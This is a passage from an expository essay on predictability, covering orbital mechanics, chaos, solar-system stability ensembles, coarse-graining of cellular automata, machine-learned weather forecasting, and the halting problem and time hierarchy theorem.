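Other orbits are nearly as easy to predict. *Parallel Algorithm for Solving Kepler's Equation on Graphics Processing Units* (2008) describes a refined version of Newton's method that converges within a few iterations for nearly every eccentricity and date. *Kepler's Goat Herd* (2021) gives an exact formula in terms of integrals, but according to *Improved Initial Guesses for Numerical Solutions of Kepler's Equation* (2024), evaluating the integrals takes longer than Newton's method, which can reach any precision with enough iterations.

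Predicting a more distant date requires a more accurate value for the length of the orbit. An error of one second in the 88-day length grows to about three hours after 11,363 orbits. Because this error grows only in proportion to time, predicting ten times further ahead takes one more decimal digit.

### Small corrections

The other planets also pull on the real Mercury, and general relativity slightly changes the effect of the Sun's gravity. Leaving out an effect is safe only if one can tell how large the resulting error might be. Physicists usually estimate the error with a small parameter, a number that measures the strength of the omitted effect. For the pull between planets, the parameter is each planet's mass divided by the Sun's, which is about 1/1000 for Jupiter and less for the others. For relativity, it is GM/(rc²), where c is the speed of light. The Sun's GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres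 and Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 57.91 million kilometres, so the parameter is about 2.5 × 10^(−8).

Relativity makes Mercury's ellipse turn slightly during each orbit, so that the perihelion moves forward. To first order in the small parameter, the advance per orbit is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) radians.

Mercury's eccentricity is 0.2056, so 1 − e² is 0.9577. The advance per orbit is 18.85 × 1.477 / (57.91 million × 0.9577) = 5.02 × 10^(−7) radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Mercury completes 415.2 orbits in a century, so the advance is 43 arcseconds a century. In 1915 Einstein found that this matched the part of the observed advance that astronomers could not attribute to the other planets.

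The terms missing from this formula are smaller by about another factor of 2.5 × 10^(−8). They should change the result by roughly a millionth of an arcsecond a century, so we know without calculating them that they hardly matter. Rule 30 has no comparable starting point. It differs from Rule 150, which has a complete theory, only when the centre and right cells are both 1, but in a random row this happens in a quarter of all neighbourhoods, which is far too often to treat as a small correction.

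A small parameter limits the error per orbit, but errors can add up over many orbits. A forecast that ignored relativity would misplace Mercury's perihelion by 43 arcseconds a century, enough to put it on the wrong side of the Sun after 1.5 million years.

Errors can also add up when two orbital periods are close to a simple ratio. Five of Jupiter's orbits take 59.3 years and two of Saturn's take 58.9, so the planets keep pulling on each other in nearly the same places. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, describes how this confused eighteenth-century mathematicians. Observations seemed to show Jupiter drifting towards the Sun and Saturn away from it. Euler and Lagrange both made errors when they tried to derive the drift from gravity. Laplace calculated that the planets' attraction should cause no lasting drift, and he suspected comets. The cause turned out to be an oscillation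 with a period of about 880 years. In the equations, its size is the planets' small masses divided by the small mismatch between their orbital rates and an exact 5:2 ratio, so it is much larger than the masses alone would suggest.

The usual way to include such effects is to add a series of ever finer corrections. Poincaré proved in 1890 that the series astronomers then used generally diverge, so beyond some point further terms stop improving the answer. Henkel (2001), in *Sur la solution de Sundman du problème des trois corps*, quotes Poincaré's view that the series are no less useful in practice, because the early terms quickly give a good enough approximation. Laskar likewise considers them very good over thousands of years, but says they cannot be used to determine whether the solar system is stable.

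### A third body

A third body that is neither small nor distant changes the problem. Describing n bodies takes 6n numbers, three for each position and three for each velocity. Henkel counts ten conserved quantities and two further simplifications, which leaves 6n − 12 unknowns, or none for two bodies and six for three. Heinrich Bruns proved in 1887 that no other conserved quantity is an algebraic function of the positions and velocities, and Poincaré extended the result to a wider class of functions.

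Popular accounts often conclude that the three-body problem has no exact solution. Henkel points out that these theorems exclude only certain methods and that the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman found an exact solution in 1909. A power series in time breaks down near a collision, so Sundman removed the collisions as follows:

1. He replaced time t by a new variable ω that passes smoothly through a collision of two bodies. It advances at least as fast as t, and much faster when two bodies are close.
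2. He proved that all three bodies can never collide at once unless their total angular momentum is zero, and he excluded that case.
3. It followed that the motion has no singularities for complex values of ω within some distance B of the real line.
4. He defined τ = tanh(πω/4B), which squeezes all of time into the interval from −1 to 1. The positions are then power series in τ that converge for every moment, past or future.

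The last step also makes the series useless in practice. Late times lie extremely close to τ = 1, with the gap 1 − τ shrinking like 2e^(−πω/2B). A series of this kind typically needs on the order of 1/(1 − τ) terms, so the number of terms grows exponentially with the time ahead, while the number of steps in a simulation grows roughly in proportion to it. *Some insights from total collapse* (2008) gives an estimate of 10^8,000,000 terms to match the precision of astronomical measurements. Even a very short stretch of one body's motion takes millions of terms, according to *The three-body problem* (2015).

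Sundman's series is therefore an exact solution but not a shortcut, whereas Kepler's equation is a shortcut even though no elementary formula solves it. A solution's usefulness for forecasting depends on how many operations it takes to compute a numerical answer.

Some starting positions make three bodies easy to predict. Lagrange found in 1772 that they can keep the shape of an equilateral triangle as they move. Henkel also mentions a more recent solution in which three equal masses follow one another around a figure of eight.

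### Merging black holes

General relativity has exact solutions for a single black hole but no known formula for two that orbit each other and merge. While the holes are far apart, GM/(rc²) is small and corrections like the one for Mercury work well. As they close in, GM/(rc²) grows toward order one and higher-order terms are no longer much smaller than the ones before them, so the approximation no longer provides a useful bound on its error.

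Physicists therefore had to simulate the merger, and learning to do so took decades. Larry Smarr simulated head-on collisions in the mid-1970s, but programs for orbiting holes tended to become unstable before the holes merged. In *Evolution of Binary Black Hole Spacetimes* (2005), the physicist Frans Pretorius followed two non-spinning holes of equal mass through a last orbit, the merger, and the settling of the resulting hole, which ended up spinning at about 70% of the maximum rate. His program left the holes' interiors out of its grid, which is possible because nothing inside a black hole can affect the outside. The American Physical Society newsletter *Matters of Gravity* (2006) reported that four other groups soon announced significant progress too.

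Researchers have since fitted surrogate models to collections of such simulations. A surrogate interpolates between the stored results and can produce the gravitational-wave signal of a new pair of black holes in a fraction of a second. Like any stored table, it is reliable only within the range it covers, in this case of mass ratios and spins, but that range includes many possible pairs. One simulation covers every total mass once its times and distances are rescaled, because the equations for black holes in empty space contain no fixed length.

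### Chaos with a formula

Three-body motion is often chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. It is tempting to give this as the reason why nobody has a shortcut for it, but a system can be chaotic and have one. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it by 4x(1 − x). If we write x as sin²θ, then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ).

Each step doubles the angle, so the value after n steps is

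x_n = sin²(2^n arcsin √x₀).

The doubling also makes the map chaotic, because any error in the angle doubles too. When θ/π is written as a binary fraction, each step moves its digits one place to the left. Digits that pass the binary point no longer matter, because sin² repeats whenever the angle grows by π. Predicting one step further therefore requires one more bit of the starting angle. Finding x to three decimals after 1,000 steps takes about 1,010 bits, or 304 decimal digits. Ordinary computer numbers have 53 bits of precision, so after about fifty steps the computed value is unrelated to the true one.

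For some starting values that are known exactly, the formula can skip ahead as many steps as the one for Rule 90. If the starting angle is π/1,000,003, the angle after a trillion steps is 2^(10^12) times that, and only the remainder of 2^(10^12) on division by 1,000,003 affects the answer. Repeated squaring finds this remainder in about forty squarings. Predicting n steps ahead from a start such as x₀ = 0.3 requires first computing about n bits of the angle, but this still takes far less work than carrying out the n steps at the necessary precision.

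Wolfram draws the same distinction in *A New Kind of Science*. Chaos theory showed that complete predictions generally require the complete initial conditions as well as the rules. If a system is irreducible, predicting it would take a great deal of work even for someone who had both. Rule 30 grown from one black cell has exactly known initial conditions, so missing information cannot explain why it is hard to predict.

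| System | Knowledge of the start needed to look ten times further ahead | Best known way to a state n steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two bodies | One more decimal digit | Kepler's equation, with work that hardly depends on n |
| x → 4x(1 − x) | Ten times as many digits | A formula, evaluated with about n bits |
| Three bodies in chaotic motion | About ten times as many digits | Running it, in about n steps |
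| Rule 30 from one black cell | None, as the start is exact | Running it, in about n² updates or slightly fewer |

More computing power helps predict Rule 30, but it does little to improve a prediction made from a formula and an inaccurate measurement. Both computing power and measurement accuracy limit predictions of chaotic three-body motion.

### How long the solar system stays predictable

In 1989 Laskar found that the solar system is chaotic. He averaged out the planets' trips round the Sun, which left equations with about 150,000 terms describing how the orbits slowly change shape and direction. He could solve these in steps of 500 years, whereas a conventional simulation that includes Mercury needs steps of half a day. He found a Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor e (about 2.7), of about five million years. His rule of thumb is that errors grow tenfold every ten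 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. By the same rule, measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately would extend the prediction by only 30 million years.

Nobody can predict where the planets will be more than about 100 million years from now, but researchers can estimate the odds of a collision by running an ensemble, a large set of simulations whose starting states differ by less than anyone can measure. Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published the best-known ensemble in 2009, with 2,501 runs that each simulated five billion years. Each run took nearly four months, and the project used seven million hours of processor time, according to *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), a statement by IMCCE, the French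 institute where they worked.

In about 1% of the 2,501 runs, or about 25, Mercury's eccentricity rose sharply, and in many of these Mercury hit Venus or the Sun. With so few cases, chance alone makes the 1% estimate uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points. In one run Mars was affected too, and the orbits of the inner planets became disordered after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau examined 201 variations of that run. Mars left the solar system in five of them, and the rest ended in collisions, including 29 between Mars and the Earth and 18 between Venus and the Earth.

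These odds depend strongly on the relativistic correction, even though its small parameter is only 2.5 × 10^(−8). Laskar reports that without the correction, the probability of a collision within five billion years is about 60%, sixty times as high as with it. Mercury's perihelion would then advance by 5.15 arcseconds a year, close to the 4.25 of Jupiter's, and Jupiter can elongate Mercury's orbit when the two rates match. Relativity adds 0.43 arcseconds a year to Mercury's rate, which makes a match less likely.

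*Long-term instability of the inner Solar System* (2022) gives another example of an approximation that works for one question and fails for another. It compares averaged equations that keep more or fewer terms of a series. When the series stops at the fourth degree, the model gives the same statistics as more complete ones for the Lyapunov time, which measures how fast errors grow. But Mercury's eccentricity exceeds 0.7 in only one of 108,000 runs, about a thousand times less often than the estimated 1%. Checking the model only on error growth would not have revealed this problem. Models that include the sixth degree come within a factor of two of the 1% estimate.

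Later ensembles mostly support the 2009 figure. Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*, ran two new sets of 2,750 simulations and combined them with two older sets, for 9,601 in total. The probability that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable is about 0.1% within three billion years and 1% within five billion. The four ensembles agreed statistically, although some included the Moon, Pluto or tides and others did not. The simulations could also use longer time steps than expected. A standard criterion for following Mercury accurately all the way to a close encounter calls for steps of 0.23 days, but in their tests steps of about nine days were short enough for stable statistics. They suggest that an ensemble doesn't have to resolve Mercury's last orbits, because most runs in which Mercury's eccentricity stays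 above 0.4 for long eventually become unstable.

Ensembles do not always agree, though. Zeebe (2015), in *Dynamic stability of the Solar System*, found that the choice of coordinates and error control changed how far Mercury's eccentricity rose on average, which is worrying because the real planets cannot depend on the software. The problem may have recurred in Kaib and Raymond (2025), *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, where only one of 1,000 runs of a practically undisturbed solar system lost a planet. The other studies suggest about ten should have. Kaib and Raymond consider bad luck and their choice of coordinates as possible reasons.

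Kaib and Raymond's main result concerns passing stars, which the older ensembles left out. Many stars pass near the Sun over five billion years, and the strength of the closest encounter is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Kaib and Raymond estimate that passing stars raise the odds of instability for Mercury by 50 to 80%, which would turn 1% into 1.5 to 1.8%. They also put the chance that the Earth collides with another planet or is thrown out of the solar system at about 0.2%. If they are right, leaving out the stars caused a larger error than the limited number of runs in the earlier ensembles, and more runs of the same model would not have revealed it.

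### Getting the answer sooner

Nobody has a formula that identifies which starting states of the solar system lead to instability. *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025) notes that a few centimetres in Mercury's starting position can separate a stable future from one in which Mercury leaves the solar system, and that no simple mechanism predicts which will happen. Rare-event sampling is a partial shortcut for estimating the odds of instability. Most runs in an ordinary ensemble are uneventful and add little information about rare events. Rare-event sampling periodically ranks the runs by how close Mercury seems to instability, copies those that seem closest, drops others, and adjusts the weight of each run to keep the final estimate unbiased. *Rare Event Sampling Improves Mercury Instability Statistics* (2021) uses this method to estimate the odds of an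 instability between two and three billion years from now, with up to 100 times less computation than direct simulation.

A single run has also become much faster. Hippke (2026), in *Mean-element Parareal*, simulates the eight planets for five billion years in about 300 billion six-day steps, which takes 5.8 hours on one processor core. The program still relies on Kepler's shortcut. In each step, it moves every planet along an ellipse by solving Kepler's equation, then adds the pull of the other planets and the relativistic correction. Solving Kepler's equation takes half the running time.

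Hippke also reduced the time to 52 minutes by using 64 cores on the same run. Splitting a run across cores is hard because each step depends on the result of the one before. His method divides the run into slices of 986 years and uses a fast approximate theory to guess the state at the start of each. The cores then simulate all the slices at once, and the program corrects the guesses and repeats until the end of each slice matches the start of the next, usually in three or four rounds. The guesses must be very accurate because Mercury completes about 4,100 orbits in a slice, so an error of one part in 10^8 in the size of its orbit puts it 0.0004 radians out of place by the end. According to Hippke, this is the first measured speed-up of a single long planetary simulation on several cores.

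The faster method takes more total work. On 16 cores it used 4.8 times as much processor time as a single core would have. It also does not let us predict further ahead, because two ordinary runs that differ only in how the computer rounds numbers diverge completely within about 100 million years.

### The same laws, different questions

The same laws of gravity apply to all these cases, so how easy a prediction is depends on the question. A series of small corrections is enough to predict an eclipse in the next century. No computer could predict the Earth's place on its orbit 200 million years from now, because nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Researchers have only been able to estimate the odds that Mercury survives for five billion years, and only by running large numbers of simulations. Jupiter is easier to predict, because the shape of its orbit varies in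 a nearly regular way for billions of years unless a star comes too close.

Whether a cellular automaton has a shortcut also depends on the question. Rule 30 has one for any fixed diagonal near its right edge, but no known shortcut for its centre column.

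## Forecasting a summary instead of every detail

Weather forecasters divide the air into boxes instead of tracking every molecule. They describe each box with a few numbers, such as temperature and wind, and predict the next values from the current ones. Physicists call this coarse-graining, and it can work even when there is no known shortcut for predicting the system's full state.

### How to test a summary

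For a row of cells, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a map that assigns a summary state to every possible block.
3. Run the system for N steps and then summarise the result.
4. Separately, summarise the starting row and apply a candidate rule to the summaries once.
5. Accept the summary if steps 3 and 4 agree for every starting row.

If f is the original rule, P the map and g the rule for the summaries, the test is

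P(f^N(x)) = g(P(x)) for every starting row x.

If this holds for one round, it holds for any number of rounds, so a forecaster can summarise the start once and then ignore the details. Checking one round takes a finite amount of work, because a block's state N steps later depends only on that block and its two neighbours.

Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. It makes a cell black when the neighbourhood was 111, 100 or 001, and white otherwise. We can group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black.

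Three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in the step before. The five earlier cells form three overlapping neighbourhoods, and each must be 111, 100 or 001. If the first was 001, the second starts with 01, and no neighbourhood that starts with 01 gives black. If the first was 100, the second must be 001, and the third then starts with 01. So all three must be 111. By the same reasoning, five black cells need seven in the step before, and seven need nine. A three-cell block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start.

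The rule "black only if all three were black" is Rule 128, which has a shortcut. A block is black after 3,000 steps if and only if it and the nearest 1,000 blocks on each side were black at the start.

Most maps fail the test. For example, suppose a block counts as black if it contains at least one black cell. The starting states 111 111 111 and 010 010 010 then have the same summary. After three steps, however, the middle block is 111 in the first case and 000 in the second, so no rule based only on the summary could predict both correctly.

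The successful summary of Rule 146 is exact but contains little information. If the starting cells are set by fair coin tosses, the probability that a given block is black is 1 in 512 after three steps and 1 in 32,768 after six. The forecast soon amounts to "no block is black", while the cells continue to form an irregular pattern.

### Israeli and Goldenfeld's search

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for summaries of all 256 rules in the family that includes Rule 30. They described this work in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and more fully in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They required the summaries to be exact, partly because these automata have no small parameter from which to build an approximation.

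In one search, they tried every map from blocks to two colours, for blocks of up to four cells. A block of four has 16 possible states, so there are 2^16 − 2 = 65,534 maps, leaving out the two that give every block the same colour. In the other, they tried to lose as little detail as possible. They merged two block states, checked whether the merger gave contradictory results, and merged those results too, until no contradiction remained or everything had merged into one state. Trying every initial pair is guaranteed to find a summary for a given block size if one exists.

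Israeli and Goldenfeld found a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped. They suspected that they had only run out of computing power. Song and Grochow (*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, 2020) later searched all two-colour summaries that follow one of the 256 rules, for blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new summaries, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for those 16 rules. Nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no summary at any block size.

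The 240 successes differ greatly in how useful they are:

| Rule | Block | What the summary records | What the summaries do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 2 cells | Whether the two cells match | Follow Rule 150, which has an algebraic shortcut |
| 146 | 3 cells | Whether all three are black | Follow Rule 128 and soon go blank |
| 184 | 2 cells | The number of black cells | Follow a three-state rule |
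| 110 | 5 cells | Whether the block is 01010 | Go blank after one round |
| 110 | 12 cells | Which of 2,965 states the block is in, out of 4,096 | Remain as complex as Rule 110 |
| 30 | None found | | |

Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic. A black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. The summary counts the cars in each pair of cells, so it shows where the jams are and how they move without recording each car's exact position. A traffic forecaster would want something close to this.

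Rule 110 matters most to the argument because it is the only one of the 256 rules that mathematicians have proved capable of any computation. One summary of it relies on 01010, a pattern that the rule can never produce. Rule 110 makes a cell white (0) only when that cell and its two neighbors were 111, 100 or 000, and checking these cases shows that no seven cells lead to 01010. The pattern can therefore appear only in the starting row. The summary marks blocks that contain the pattern, so it goes blank after one round and stays blank. This prediction is correct for all time, but it covers only whether that one pattern is present.

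The other summaries of Rule 110 merge block states that lead to the same future. Only one of the 64 states is redundant with blocks of six cells, but 1,131 of the 4,096 states (28%) are redundant with blocks of twelve. Merging them shrinks the rule table, but the remaining states are as hard to predict as before. The review *Prediction* (2010) describes Rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" when coarse-grained, which is more than these results support.

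Rule 30 has no missing patterns, so a summary of it would have to rely on something else. For any pattern, we can construct an earlier row by choosing its two rightmost cells freely and working out the rest from right to left, as in Jen's proof.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also tried to explain why summaries are so common. With blocks of two, about a third of the 256 rules had a two-colour summary, compared with one in 16 million randomly chosen rules of the same size. The table for updating a block of N cells grows enormously with N, but the program that generates it stays the same length, so the table is highly compressible. They conjectured that this regularity makes a summary almost certain to exist for large enough blocks. Their experiments with artificial rules fit the conjecture, including some that excluded missing-pattern summaries, but they did not prove it. Rule 30's tables are equally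 compressible, but nobody has found a summary for it.

### What a summary leaves out

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a summary can discard. Changing an irrelevant detail makes no difference in the long run, while changing a relevant one alters the later pattern. Discarding irrelevant details, as the twelve-cell summary of Rule 110 does, saves some work but leaves a system of the same complexity. The summary of Rule 146 discards relevant details. Recolouring one cell in a block can cause differences that spread without limit, but the change never affects the summary if the block was not all black either before or after it.

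A summary can be much simpler than the system only if it leaves out relevant details. Those details remain hard to predict, but the summary does not depend on them. Israeli and Goldenfeld give an artificial example in which each cell holds a letter, updated by Rule 110, and a digit, updated by Rule 128. Predicting the whole state is as hard as predicting Rule 110, but predicting the digits is trivial. In *Semipredictable dynamical systems*, García-Morales (2015) builds automata with several such layers, some of which can be predicted exactly even when the whole cannot.

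### Why averages can obey simple laws

The pressure of a gas is a summary of this kind. Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces between two walls a distance L apart, with speed u toward one of them. It hits that wall once every 2L/u seconds and gives it a push of 2mu each time, so its average force is mu²/L. Adding up N molecules that move in all directions in a box of volume V gives the pressure

P = N m ⟨v²⟩ / (3V),

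where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed. Collisions between molecules change their individual speeds, but the total energy, and with it ⟨v²⟩, stays the same. The pressure of an isolated gas therefore does not depend on which molecules collide, although each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

The number of molecules also matters. A sum of N independent contributions grows in proportion to N, while its random variation grows only as √N. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, so the number in its left half typically varies by about six parts in a trillion.

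Fluid mechanics applies the same idea to small parcels. A cube of air a hundredth of a millimetre across still holds about 25 billion molecules. Apart from outside forces and heating, only what crosses its sides can change its mass, momentum and energy. Collisions quickly even out differences inside it. A few numbers per parcel are then enough to predict their next values to a very good approximation. This removes the molecules from the problem, but the resulting equations usually have no known general solution for turbulent flow, so forecasters still have to run them step by step.

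Averages become unreliable when the parts vary together. If every pair of parts has a correlation of 0.01, the average of a million parts is about as uncertain as the average of 100 independent ones, and adding more parts hardly helps. Summaries also fail when a system amplifies small events. A bottle of very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point until a speck of dust makes it all freeze, and its average temperature is not enough to predict when that will happen. Averages also don't describe any particular part, so we can't use the pressure in a room to predict where a given molecule will be.

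### Learned weather models

Weather forecasting is a practical test of whether machine learning can find shortcuts that physicists have missed. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which solves the equations of the atmosphere numerically, alongside the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network trained on past weather. The single-forecast version of AIFS has been operational since 25 February 2025, according to Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. A version that produces an ensemble of 51 forecasts followed on 1 July.

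The learned system runs ten times faster than the IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy, according to Kocsis and Baran (2026) in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*. ECMWF's user guide, *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, gives a running time of less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

The learned ensemble's accuracy depends on what it predicts. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compared the two ensembles over a year of forecasts, up to 15 days ahead. The learned ensemble was up to 25% better for conditions in the upper air. It was also better for temperature near the ground, and for rain in the first half of the forecast. It was worse for wind ten metres above the ground and for temperatures at the highest level tested.

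Kocsis and Baran checked wind forecasts from July to November 2025 against measurements from 9,246 weather stations. The physics-based forecasts were substantially better at every range from one to fifteen days. After they statistically corrected each system's forecasts using its past errors, the gap was much smaller and was significant mainly for the first days. ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, so these results are for slightly older versions.

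The two ensembles also differ in how well they forecast extreme events. When a storm brought up to 446 millimetres of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps in April 2025, both gave early signs of an extreme event but predicted too little rain, and the learned ensemble predicted even less than the other. Two weeks later, the learned ensemble forecast the temperatures in a French heatwave more accurately. *WP-MIP*, an international comparison of weather models by McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), reports that learned models make highly accurate ten-day forecasts but smooth out small features, make tropical cyclones too weak and leave out some of the quantities that weather services need.

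The smoothing comes partly from training. Many early models learned to minimise the average squared error, which penalises a slightly misplaced storm twice, once where the model predicted it and once where it actually occurred. A weak, blurred storm scores better. The AIFS ensemble uses a different training method that reduces this problem. Another remedy is a hybrid, in which the learned model steers the large-scale flow of a physics-based model that fills in the details.

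The AIFS still steps forward in time, starting each step from its previous prediction. Each step covers six hours, compared with a few minutes for the IFS, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. A forecast twice as long takes twice as many steps. The saving is therefore a large constant factor, like the one from updating Rule 30 in blocks, and a forecaster still can't jump directly to day 15.

The AIFS also needs less computation partly because it uses a coarser summary of the atmosphere. It has a grid spacing of about 30 kilometres and 13 vertical levels, while the IFS has 9 kilometres and 137 levels, so the AIFS has less than a hundredth as many grid points. It also depends on physics-based forecasting for its starting state and for much of its training data, which combine past observations with a physics-based model. Machine learning lets forecasters advance a summary of the atmosphere in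 large steps with less computation, which is very valuable to them, but they still have to compute the forecast step by step.

### A cell model whose outcome appears late

Machine learning did much worse in a study that asked it to predict the final state directly from the initial state. The study was a series of computer experiments on one model, and its authors state that they did not establish computational irreducibility. Antipov (2026) reported on it in September 2026 under the headline *Ученые математически доказали, что знать будущее нельзя даже без случайностей* ("Scientists have mathematically proved that it is impossible to know the future even without randomness"), but the study did not prove this.

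The model is a cellular automaton loosely based on cells that communicate by releasing two kinds of molecule. Each cell is in one of four states and updates by a fixed rule based on the signals it receives from itself and the other cells. The main experiments used a 14-by-14 grid whose opposite edges join. From a random start, the grid always ends in a static pattern, straight moving waves or spiral waves, after hundreds to tens of thousands of steps. The researchers reran one starting grid 588 times, changing a single random cell each time. About half of these changes led to a different kind of outcome.

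They then ran a million random starting states and trained six kinds of machine-learning model, including neural networks, to predict from the starting state whether the outcome would be static. They used up to 850,000 runs for training and kept 100,000 for the final test. Every model did no better than guessing, scoring about 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on static and moving outcomes. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because 73.4% of runs ended in motion, and a model could have matched that score by always answering "moving". More data and larger models did not help.

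This is good evidence that no simple statistical clue in the starting state reveals the outcome, but weaker evidence that no shortcut exists. The researchers also measured how much each cell alone reveals about the outcome and found almost nothing, but such a test can miss easy rules that involve many cells. For example, if the outcome depended on whether the number of black cells was even, no single cell would reveal anything, but counting the black cells would give the answer. Anyone who knows the exact starting state can also run this small model to the end, as the researchers did a million times.

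Their attempt to find a summary was more successful. The four states form a cycle, like four positions of a clock hand. The researchers call a point a vortex if the hands turn through a full circle, clockwise or anticlockwise, as you go around it. Vortices soon form and wander, and they disappear in pairs, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. The outcome is spiral waves if a pair survives, and static or straight waves if they all disappear.

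The vortices seem to move at random. A model in which particles walk randomly and opposites vanish when they meet reproduced how the number of vortices falls over time. Across grid sizes, its predictions of how long the last pair survives correlated at 0.95 with the real times, although they would correlate strongly anyway because both grow with grid size. The model predicts averages over many runs, but it cannot predict whether a particular pair will meet, because that depends on details that the summary leaves out.

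Some runs show a warning sign before they end. Chains of cells in the same state connect each pair of vortices, and some of these chains belong to loops that wrap around the whole grid. These loops become rarer before the last pair of vortices vanishes. They disappeared hundreds of steps beforehand in runs with a static outcome, but only tens of steps beforehand in runs with straight waves. Runs with spiral waves showed no comparable sign. A forecaster tracking the loops could stop some simulations early, but would still have to run most of each one.

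### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems have some predictable features. MathWorld's entry *Computational Irreducibility* quotes his 2002 book on the "superficial computational reducibility" that often remains when the rules are simple. When Rule 30 starts from one black cell, a short calculation shows whether a given cell lies outside the growing triangle and must therefore be white. In Rule 110, one can skip some steps while the few moving structures are far apart. Wolfram now calls such features pockets of reducibility. In a July 2026 essay, he argued that formal proofs about programs rely on them, but that no finite summary can capture everything an irreducible system does.

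Israeli and Goldenfeld object that Wolfram's distinction between superficial and other predictable features is not well defined. In Rule 110, discarding patterns that can no longer occur shrinks the update table for 21-cell blocks to about 3% of its full size. They call this reduction superficial because it saves only a constant factor, but add that the word would not fit if nearly all patterns turned out to be missing at larger block sizes.

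If an irreducible system can have any number of predictable features, a forecaster cannot tell from irreducibility alone whether a given forecast is possible. The automaton with letters and digits is irreducible if Rule 110 is, yet someone who needs only the digits can predict them as far ahead as they like. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because physicists usually ask about summaries.

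If a system is irreducible in Wolfram's sense, no single fast method can answer every question about it, so forecasters have to find and test each summary separately. But anyone who argues that a particular quantity is unpredictable because the system is irreducible still has to show that the quantity has no shortcut of its own.

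## Proving that no shortcut exists

Nobody has found a shortcut for Rule 30's centre column in forty years, but someone still might. A proof that none exists must rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Alan Turing showed in 1936 how such a proof can work: from any supposed method of prediction, one can build a program that the method gets wrong.

### The halting problem

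The halting problem is to decide, given any program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program gives an answer only if it finishes, because a program that has run for a billion steps might still stop at the next one.

Suppose that a program H always decides correctly. Given a program p and an input x, it prints "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs for ever. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so it can also serve as an input. With H as a component, we can write a program D that takes any program text p and does the following:

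1. Run H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
2. If H prints "yes", loop for ever.
3. If H prints "no", stop.

D can now take its own text as input. If D stops, then H printed "yes", and D should have looped for ever. If D runs for ever, then H printed "no", and D should have stopped. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. The proof does not depend on how H works, so it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

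A problem that no program can solve for every input is called undecidable. The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops, is undecidable only because it sets no time limit. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps. Forecasters usually want to predict what will happen by a particular date, so they need to know how much work it takes to learn what a program will have done by step t.

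### The same argument with a deadline

Suppose that a predictor F can tell what any program will have done after t steps, and takes only t/2 steps to do so. It prints 1 if the program has stopped and printed 1 by step t, and 0 otherwise. We can build another contrary program D, which takes a program text p and a number t:

1. Run F to predict what p will have done after t steps, if its input is p and t.
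2. Print the opposite of the prediction and stop.

When D is given its own text and t = 1,000,000, running F takes at most 500,000 steps. Copying the input and reversing the answer add a few more, say 1,000, so D finishes well within the limit. D prints 0 if F predicted 1, and 1 if F predicted 0. F is wrong in both cases, so no predictor can be this fast and always right.

The contradiction disappears if F takes t steps or more, because D then misses its deadline and F correctly predicts 0. Running the program is one of these slower predictors. It is therefore close to the best possible method for predicting what an arbitrary program will have done by step t.

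Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. Let f(n) and g(n) be two time limits for inputs of length n, such as n² and n³. In its now-standard form, the theorem says that if g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), then some problem can be solved within g(n) steps but not within f(n) steps. The logarithm allows for the extra steps a universal machine needs to imitate another machine. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions, so nobody will ever find n²-step methods for all the problems that can be solved in n³ steps.

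The theorem rules out a single fast predictor for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular program, such as the excellent one for Rule 90. The program D that contradicts the predictor F contains F, so a different predictor would need a different D. A predictor could still be fast and correct for every program that anyone cares about and fail only for programs written to contradict it.

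Later work produced problems that are hard on nearly all inputs. Michael Rabin proved in 1960 that for any computable time limit, there is a yes-or-no problem for which every correct program exceeds the limit on all but finitely many inputs. Manuel Blum found in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, because for each program there is another that is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. A system may therefore have shortcuts but no best one. But Rabin and Blum constructed their problems to have these properties, using arguments similar to the one above, and their proofs don't apply to a rule such as Rule 30 that someone wrote down for other reasons.

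### How a simple rule can inherit the hardness

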